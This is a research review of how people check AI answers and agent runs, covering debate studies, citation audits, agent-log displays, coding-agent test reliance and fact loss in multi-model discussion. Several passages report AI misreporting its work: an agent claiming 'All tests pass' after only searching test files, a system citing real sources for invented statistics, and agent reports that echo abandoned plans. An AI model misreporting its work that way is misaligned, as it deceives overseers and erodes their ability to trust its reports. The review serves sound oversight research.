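Evidence for extra rounds is weak. Parrish and colleagues asked judges for a verdict after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and accuracy went from 72.8% to 72.2%. When the researchers rewarded judges more strongly for abstaining if unsure, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7% between the two verdicts. But it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, for judges who saw only extracts from the story and no arguments.

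The judges in Michael and colleagues' study could end a debate whenever they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge has just changed their mind. Both rules are sensible, but a quarter of the wrong verdicts is only about six debates, too few to show that another round would have changed the outcome.

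In Khan's experiment, judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate by asking questions or only read it. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever is unclear. The result is convenient for designers because a reviewer can read a finished debate at any time.

Researchers have tested more variations of debate with AI judges than with people. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect. These results may not hold for people, because AI judges have weaknesses of their own, such as favouring longer arguments even when they are worse.

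Judges' mistakes in a study by Khan and colleagues suggest that better quotations would help people judge debates more than extra text would. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Some judges would still like more to read. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge, seven wanted more than three rounds, and none said they usually made up their mind after the first round.

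## Sources and evidence checks the reviewer can repeat

Judges in the debate experiments relied mostly on quotations, which software had marked as genuine. Most explanations offer nothing so easy to check, which *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives as the reason they so often fail to improve decisions. Fok and Weld argue that for an explanation to help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, it must let the person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For a single decision, they think it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer.

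### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding the route might take a person several minutes, but following the line takes seconds, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

If a problem takes s minutes to solve and c minutes to check, and the AI is right with probability p, a person who checks first and solves only after a failed check spends an average of

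c + (1 − p) × s

minutes. This is less than s whenever c is less than p × s. With an AI that is right 75% of the time and a problem that takes 20 minutes, a reliable check saves time if it takes less than 15. Even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, their accuracy rises to 82%.

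Some explanations allow only part of a check. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect people to need the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, in the clinic's choice of refrigerator, the ten-year cost of the €4,900 model means little to a reviewer who can't see the cost of the other one.

A quoted line can settle some questions. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, a person who trusts the encyclopaedia can accept the answer at once. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a genuine sentence praising the special effects, the critic may still go on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find that out, which was the original task. A quotation can't settle a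 prediction either, such as whether a refrigerator will last ten years or whether a defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 cases and did in the other five. Teams did better than both the person and the AI alone in only three of the 24, and those three also did so without the explanations. In the other group, every team did better than either partner alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement. One of the five was the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which looked less successful after Recchia and colleagues reanalysed it.

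### Links beside an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help people judge an answer. They gave 308 people trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight, with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The AI gave its answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

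| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the wrong answers to these questions sound more plausible. Explanations made them accept more answers of both kinds. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002).

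Adding an explanation to the links raised F again, from 68.2% to 76.9%, but it also raised H. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, reviewers who saw only the links would reject about 9 more wrong answers, but also almost 60 more right answers, than reviewers who saw both. Showing only the links would therefore be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 6.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

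Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Across all cases with links, participants opened at least one in 26%.

| What people did | H | F | H − F, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened a link | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 |
| Had links but opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
| Had no links | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 |

People who opened links spent about twice as long on the question. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so opening the links may not account for all of the benefit. The linked pages were generally accurate, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Others treated links as a sign of quality without reading them. For example, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no sources. That habit would mislead them if a system attached links that did not support its answers.

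People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it did not (83.3%). In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone can divide the two figures and see that the share is about half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and all three supported wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject right answers.

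### Reading the source text

In an earlier experiment, some people read the source text itself. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw one of the following: ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim, or the paragraphs together with the verdict and explanation. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

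| Display | Agreed with a right verdict (H) | Agreed with a wrong verdict (F) | H − F, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |

Only the groups that received the explanation saw GPT-3.5's verdict. For the other groups, the table shows how often people reached the same verdict without seeing it. Each group had 16 people, so the gaps between the three best displays are weak evidence that one is better than another.

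The paragraphs helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with them, compared with 1.0 minute with the explanation. Overall accuracy was about the same (73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation), and both groups were less accurate than GPT-3.5 alone. Ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, and for almost one claim in five they lacked some of the necessary evidence. By Fok and Weld's standard, checking them took too much work for the certainty it gave. A reviewer needs the sentence that contains the evidence, with the rest of the page available for context.

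GPT-3.5 is out of date, but experiments with newer models have found similar effects. In the Arizona experiment, where people had no sources, seeing arguments for and against an answer also made them stricter. In both Si's and Kim's experiments, people who already had sources accepted more wrong answers when they also saw an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation.

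Reviewers may not check a source even when it is one click away. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 21 people evaluate AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a product. Six people noticed that one recommendation broke a requirement the user had stated, but only one noticed that another contradicted one of its own sources. People could find the broken requirement by comparing two texts on the screen, but they had to open the source to find the factual error.

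### What a display may call a check

In the refrigerator example, a synthesiser could write that model C checked the electricity price. The display could also link to the clinic's contract, or print the relevant line of it beside the claim. A designer might mark all three with the same green tick, although each lets the reviewer establish something different.

| What the display shows | What the reviewer can establish | What remains open |
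| --- | --- | --- |
| "Model C checked the contract" | That a model wrote this sentence | Whether C opened the contract, and what price it sets |
| A link to the contract | That the contract exists and, after finding the right clause, what price it sets | The price, until the reviewer reads the clause |
| The line with the price, linked to its page | Whether the line supports the claim | Whether another clause changes the price, or a newer contract exists |

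A model's statement that it checked something is weak evidence. Microsoft's Critique requires a precise citation for every key claim, but a citation doesn't show that a model read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often research systems opened the links they cited. OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30% of them and OpenAI's Luna 9% to 19%, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 opened at most 3.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 2.3%. These models mostly cited pages from search results, which usually include extracts. A model can cite a page correctly without opening it, but it may have missed a qualification outside the extract.

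If the display prints a passage, a program should copy it from the page, because a model may misquote it. Extracts are also more reliable than summaries of several pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined AI-Q, an Nvidia research system in which several agents pass information to one that writes the report. Only 3.8% of its word-for-word extracts were misleading out of context. But 71% of the sampled sentences in notes its agents wrote from several pages had a mistake, counting missing and incomplete citations.

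A calculation needs its inputs as well as its result. For the refrigerators, the display could print

€4,000 + 2 × 3,650 × €0.30 = €6,190

€4,900 + 1 × 3,650 × €0.30 = €5,995

where 3,650 is the number of days in ten years. A reviewer can repeat this on a phone, and can replace 30 cents with 20 to see the recommendation reverse. For a software test, the equivalent is the test itself, its output and the version of the program that it ran on. Screenshots linked to an agent's claims can do the same for work on websites.

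*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that research reports should link every key claim to specific evidence, keep contradictions visible, and take little effort to check. A full log of the system's searches doesn't meet this standard, because the reviewer still has to work out which page supports which claim.

### How often citations support the claim

A reviewer can't assume that a claim is supported because its citation links to a relevant page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations and used a judge model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

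More searching made the citations worse. GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its claims when it could use its search tools only twice, but 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Almost all the links still worked, so a reviewer who only tested the links would not have noticed the decline.

These figures may be too harsh. The judge model, when uncertain, counted a claim as unsupported, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage. Audits also differ in their methods. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher figures on another benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude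 with search. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer has no good reason to assume every citation is sound.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Hirsch and colleagues found that the cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports. About 31% of the errors were statements with no basis in what the agents had received. The rest were problems such as missing or incomplete citations, which a reviewer might fix by finding the right page. In reports from TrajectoryKit, a weaker system, the cited sources supported only 7% of such sentences, and 95% of the errors were statements with no basis in what the agents had received. TrajectoryKit repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented.

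In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report, which does much the same job as a synthesiser. When Hirsch and colleagues gave this agent word-for-word extracts instead of other agents' notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. A system that keeps the extracts for its synthesiser can also show them to the reviewer with little extra work.

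### How often people open sources

Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center found that people clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. The data are from March 2025, when 88% of these summaries cited three or more sources, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Many of these people probably wanted a quick fact and had no duty to check it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

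Experiments find more checking, perhaps because participants know researchers are watching. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people opened sources for 46% of responses, or 37% if the AI had first asked about their preferences. When Kim and colleagues asked people in a small study to think aloud as they worked, the figure was 64%, compared with 26% in their online experiment.

The amount of work discourages people from checking sources. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI summaries for medical questions averaged 283 words. Of the 3,481 summaries, 327 cited nothing, and the rest had 8.5 citations on average. At two minutes per source, checking 8.5 citations would take 17 minutes, while reading the summary takes little more than one. Opening every link in a whole research report is unrealistic, so a reviewer has to choose which sources to check.

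### Three checks for ten claims

Checking claims at random is a poor way to judge a single answer. If three of ten claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks three at random has a 29% chance (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) of missing every error. Even an error the reviewer finds may not affect the decision.

Suppose the synthesiser makes ten claims in recommending the €4,900 refrigerator, and the reviewer has time to check three. To choose which three, the reviewer can estimate the chance that each claim is wrong enough to change the decision, then multiply that chance by the harm the error would do. Buying the €4,900 refrigerator when the other would have been cheaper counts as 1 unit of harm, and buying one that spoils vaccines counts as 50. The chances in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

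| Claim | Chance of a decisive error | Harm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The €4,900 model stays between 2 and 8 °C | 1% | 50 | 0.50 |
| The clinic pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Both refrigerators will last ten years | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| The dearer model costs €4,900 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| The cheaper model costs €4,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| The cheaper model uses 2 kilowatt-hours a day | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
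| The dearer model uses 1 kilowatt-hour a day | 4% | 1 | 0.04 |
| The saving is about €195 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| The dearer model is quieter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Its manufacturer dates from 1985 | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer should check the temperature range, the price of electricity and the €4,900 purchase price. An error in the temperature range is unlikely but would do the most damage. The models' answers differed on the price of electricity, and the recommendation depends on it. A 4% rise in the price of the more expensive refrigerator would also reverse the recommendation, because the expected saving is small. The claim about ten years of use has a higher score than the purchase price, but the reviewer can't settle it in a few minutes. The last two claims may well be wrong, but the recommendation doesn't depend on them.

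If these three checks catch every error in the claims they cover, they cut the total expected harm of 1.11 by 0.80, or 72%. Three checks chosen at random would cut it by about 26% on average. When checks take different amounts of time, the reviewer should divide each score by the minutes needed. A supplier's quote that lists both purchase prices would cover two claims at once. A program can redo the arithmetic, so the reviewer doesn't need to use a check on the €195.

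In practice, reviewers will have to guess these chances. A claim deserves more suspicion if the models disagreed about it, if it combines several sources, or if it gives a precise statistic without a supporting passage. A claim that could do serious harm is worth checking even if the models agree on it. Reviewers should also be careful with topics the system has asked them about. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic the AI had asked them about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. The AI had followed their preferences but broken a separate requirement.

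If a check fails, the reviewer should correct the claim and recalculate, or send the answer back. If all three pass, the reviewer still knows little about the other seven claims, because they chose these three for their importance rather than at random. An organisation that wants to measure how reliable its system's citations are should check a random sample of claims from many answers. For a single answer, the system could suggest claims to check and show the evidence beside them. The reviewer should still choose at least one claim, because models that all missed an error are unlikely to suggest checking it.

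## Following a long agent run: the steps, or the requirements and assumptions

A reviewer can't choose to check a claim that the system doesn't state, and systems don't state every decision behind an answer. For example, a system that can't find a price may guess one, use it in a calculation and report only the total.

Most research on this problem concerns single agents, which are models that carry out a task by browsing the web, running programs or editing files. An agent leaves a log of its steps. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final report made four claims. Web-browsing logs are shorter but mostly irrelevant to a reviewer. *HANSEL* (2026) reports an average of 12 steps per task, only 3 of which contained evidence for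 the answer.

An agent's log lists actions, while the record of a multi-model deliberation is mostly arguments. But both are too long to read in full, and the line that matters could be anywhere. The two overlap in products such as Microsoft's Council, whose models do their own research.

### The full log

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, published three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

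In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and followed its work in the standard display, which shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They could correct the plan or take over the browser, so a wrong result was a failure of both the person and the agent. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes. The third task was to find out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two, planning four visits a year, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer.

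In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

The researchers marked generously, counting the agent's default choices as right unless the participant had asked for something else. One default was that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied daily, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. None of these choices is a mistake, but a family can't use the answer without knowing which one the agent made.

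The agent's assumptions were hard to predict, too. For the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently assumed that the same family did live in Washington.

Some of the log's entries were false, so even a careful reader could be misled. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the pizza order and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. The last display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. In all three, users could click to open screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full log was available alongside.

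To see how these displays differ, suppose the agent finds that an adult ticket to the aquarium costs $40, a two-year-old gets in free, and an annual family pass costs $300. (These prices are invented.) It can't find the price for a five-year-old, so it estimates $30. Four visits would then cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, and the agent reports that the pass saves $140.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | Where the guess appears |
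| --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | Dozens of actions and screenshots | In one line somewhere in the middle |
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → find pass price → calculate saving | Nowhere, though the screenshot behind the first box lacks a child's price |
| Cited summary | "Four visits cost $440, so the pass saves $140" | Nowhere, though the screenshot behind "$440" lacks a child's price |
| Requirements and assumptions | Adult price and pass price ticked, child's price not ticked; "assumes the family lives outside Washington" | In the list itself |

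If the child's ticket really costs $20, the saving is $100. If the family lives in Washington, and residents pay $30 for an adult and $15 for a child, four visits cost exactly $300 and the pass saves nothing. A reviewer with the list learns of both problems without opening anything. But the researchers wrote the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

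Participants had to decide whether completed answers were right. Each display came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Time per wrong answer | Time per answer overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 min | 6.5 min |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 min | 6.5 min |
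| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 min | 8.7 min |

The list of requirements did best, but the comparison is weak. Each display had its own questions, so the list's questions may have been easier. Participants could also answer "insufficient information". Each display was shown with two wrong answers, and the researchers counted that response as correct for both with the cited summary, but for only one with each other display. With 23 judgements per display, the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the list has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

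People also spent the most time with the list and consulted the full log more often when using it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary). Some of the list's success may have come from this extra work.

None of the displays made checking much quicker than doing the task. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. Their estimates averaged 7.1 to 7.7 minutes across the three displays, and the reviews took 6.5 to 8.7 minutes. The comparison is rough because the estimates were capped at "10+" and the review times included thinking aloud and typing answers. Still, a display fails Fok and Weld's test for a useful explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

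### A reasonable process with a wrong result

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." In the aquarium example, finding the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting is the right method. The answer is wrong because one of the numbers is a guess, and the flowchart shows the method but not that number.

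This would explain why people caught the fewest errors with the flowchart. A flowchart can still expose a missing step. One participant rightly rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by parents because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But when every expected step is present, someone checking the answer may take the plan as proof that the agent carried it out well.

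Other participants were reassured by the amount of evidence. One accepted a wrong answer because they saw support for every criterion they could think of. Several thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed something, sometimes because they had opened only one of several screenshots.

Leaving out the process also caused problems. One participant found the context "very torn apart" in the list of requirements, and another could not combine the separate items into a decision. The order of the cited summary was also a problem. If an agent makes a mistake early on, a reviewer can distrust everything that depends on it, but those dependencies are harder to see in a summary that begins with the result.

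Participants particularly liked seeing what the agent had failed to find. One ranked the list first for this reason and said the other two displays conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". A designer could add failed searches to any of the displays. For example, a flowchart could have a box that reads "child's price not found, estimated at $30".

### The combined display

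For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions next to the full log and linked them, so that clicking on a requirement scrolled the log to the step and screenshot behind it. They also replaced the simple ticks with a green tick for a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark for one whose status was unknown, and a red cross for one the evidence contradicted. Participants in the second study had asked for this arrangement of an overview with detail on demand.

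Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with the combined display and four with a plain log. Half the answers in each set of four were wrong, and the researchers balanced which set people saw with which display. Participants could use the web freely, had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

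| | Plain log | Combined display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (H) | 92% (22 of 24) | 100% (24 of 24) |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 46% (11 of 24) | 46% (11 of 24) |
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
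| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the combined display only because people accepted two right answers that were rejected with the plain log. Two answers are too few to show that the combined display raises H.

The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. For the time people took to reject a wrong answer, g was −0.65, which corresponds to the 41 seconds saved. Its interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, which would mean no saving. For confidence after accepting a wrong answer, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The evidence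 that the display made people more confident in their mistakes is slightly stronger than the evidence that it saved them time, though both rest on a few dozen judgements.

With the plain log, people rated their confidence much lower after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one. An organisation could have used this difference by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer accepted an answer with low confidence. The difference disappeared with the combined display, so low confidence was no longer a sign that an accepted answer might be wrong.

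Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks may be partly to blame. Each tick here could be based only on the agent's own account, yet a row of them looks like the result of an inspection. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They could not tell whether the agent had searched widely enough. One said they were trusting it to have done a complete search, "but I can't really check that".

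Web access may have hidden a real difference between the displays, because many participants used it to do the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. But a working product would need a model to write the requirements and assumptions, and the model would make mistakes that the researchers' handwritten versions did not contain.

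A designer could keep the list of requirements but show a green tick only after a program or the reviewer has confirmed that a requirement is met. Until then, the requirement could carry a neutral label such as "agent reports this as met". Nobody seems to have tested whether this would make reviewers' confidence better match their accuracy.

### Finding a step is easier than judging an answer

Detail on demand seems to work far better when people know what they are looking for. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a map of a coding agent's steps. The map shows failed actions in red, and each step opens to show its details. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real logs, half with the map and half with the ordinary text log. With the map, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100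 seconds with the text log.

Participants were asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They therefore started with something specific to find, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to work out whether anything was wrong at all. A map can mark an action in red if the software records a failure, such as a web search hitting a usage limit. Estimating a ticket price produces no error message, so it would look like a successful step.

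A multi-model system has one advantage here, because its models may make different assumptions. A lone agent has little reason to mention the electricity price it assumes, but when two models use different prices, anyone who compares their calculations can see that the price was an assumption. For the clinic's refrigerators, the synthesiser could turn such differences into a list:

- **Requirement:** the refrigerator keeps vaccines between 2 and 8 °C. No model confirmed this.
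- **Assumption:** electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Model A used 20 cents, which reverses the recommendation.
- **Assumption:** both refrigerators last ten years. All three models assumed this. If they last less than about 8.2 years, the cheaper one is the better choice.

The last item would be the easiest to miss because the models did not disagree about it. Listing the requirements before the run would help only partly because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, many assumptions arise at points nobody can predict.

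### What developers do instead of reading the log

Software developers already review long agent runs as part of their jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, so the group is not typical of the profession.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Before a run, they wrote standing instructions, restricted what the agent could delete, and drafted a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They mostly gave agents small jobs that took no more than about a minute, which kept the logs and code short. In a multi-model system, the models could similarly settle one question, such as the clinic's electricity price, and let the reviewer check the answer before moving on to the recommendation.

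How closely developers read the result depended on what it was for. One approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Corrections were tiresome because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, and the developer then had to review everything again. A reviewer who sends an answer back to a panel of models would face the same problem unless the display marks what has changed.

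Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers use when they review finished work:

- They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.
- They skim the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

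One developer also gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is an informal council, and it has the same weakness as other councils because the agents may make the same mistake.

A plan is a poor substitute for the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A developer who compared the plan with the report could therefore find that they matched even though the agent had done something else. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model extracted the plans and about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text.

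But developers were no more likely to later modify the agent's code in sessions where it had strayed from the plan (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35), so straying was not a sign of bad work. Agents often have good reasons to change course. A display that flags every departure from the plan would give reviewers more to read without pointing them to the errors.

### Passing tests

Relying on tests makes more sense than relying on a plan, because a test checks the code itself. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. But this works only if the tests are run. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files.

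Even a real pass covers only what the test examines. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

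In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks. In 23 of these, they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, they examined a particular requirement. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two defects by other means.

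In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it either, even though the program was also required to handle cancellations. But a charge followed by an equal refund should bring the total to zero, so any other result would expose the defect.

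After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had turned out. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They still made extra checks about as often, but got better at recognising the evidence of a defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The defects also varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of them in one task and 75% in another.

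A list of requirements could help reviewers decide what to check. Beside the automatic test results, the display could show the requirements that no test covers, such as "refunds: not tested". Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting untested requirements this way, but did not try it in their experiment.

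## Whether the visible discussion contains what decided the answer

A reviewer can question an untested refund or an assumed electricity price only if some model mentioned it and the display still includes it. When models discuss a question for several rounds, their later answers often omit facts from their first ones. If only one model has a decisive fact, it may not mention it to the others, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what changed its answer.

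### Facts that disappear between rounds

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts models still mention after a discussion. They used 710 personal disputes from Reddit, where the question was whether the poster was in the wrong, and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question.

1. GPT-5 split each case into separate facts, about 12 for a dispute and 16 for a news story. It marked about eight of them as critical, meaning that they could influence the answer.
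2. Each model received five or six of the facts and an assigned opinion, and wrote a post that was supposed to mention all its facts. Together, the models held every fact.
3. In each of three rounds, the models read one another's latest posts and rewrote their own as a single paragraph. Their instructions told them to keep the facts they knew as far as possible.
4. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the new posts contained.

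The table shows the share of the news stories' critical facts that at least one model still mentioned when every model could read all the others.

| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

After three rounds, the models had lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts, across both kinds of case and every arrangement. Repeated rewriting explains only part of this loss. When GPT-4.1 rewrote its posts three times without reading any others, 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories disappeared, compared with 67.8% after a discussion.

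The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a well-built system. Once the discussion began, each model received only the latest posts and not its original list of facts, so a fact was hard to recover once every model had left it out. A single paragraph also has little room for eight facts. GPT-5 applied the label "critical" loosely, marking more than half of the facts, and its choices matched those of human annotators 77% of the time.

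In one of the disputes, a couple had each spent about $1,000 on a holiday abroad, but the boyfriend's passport had expired. His girlfriend had reminded him several times and now planned to say nothing more and travel alone if he didn't renew it. One of the GPT-4.1 models first argued that she was wrong. After three rounds it leaned towards her side, and its post contained two of its six original facts and one it had picked up from another model. The post no longer mentioned a passport, so someone who read only that post would not have known what the couple were arguing about. The missing facts may not have caused the model to change its position, because its new argument, that constant reminders were bad for the relationship, is reasonable.

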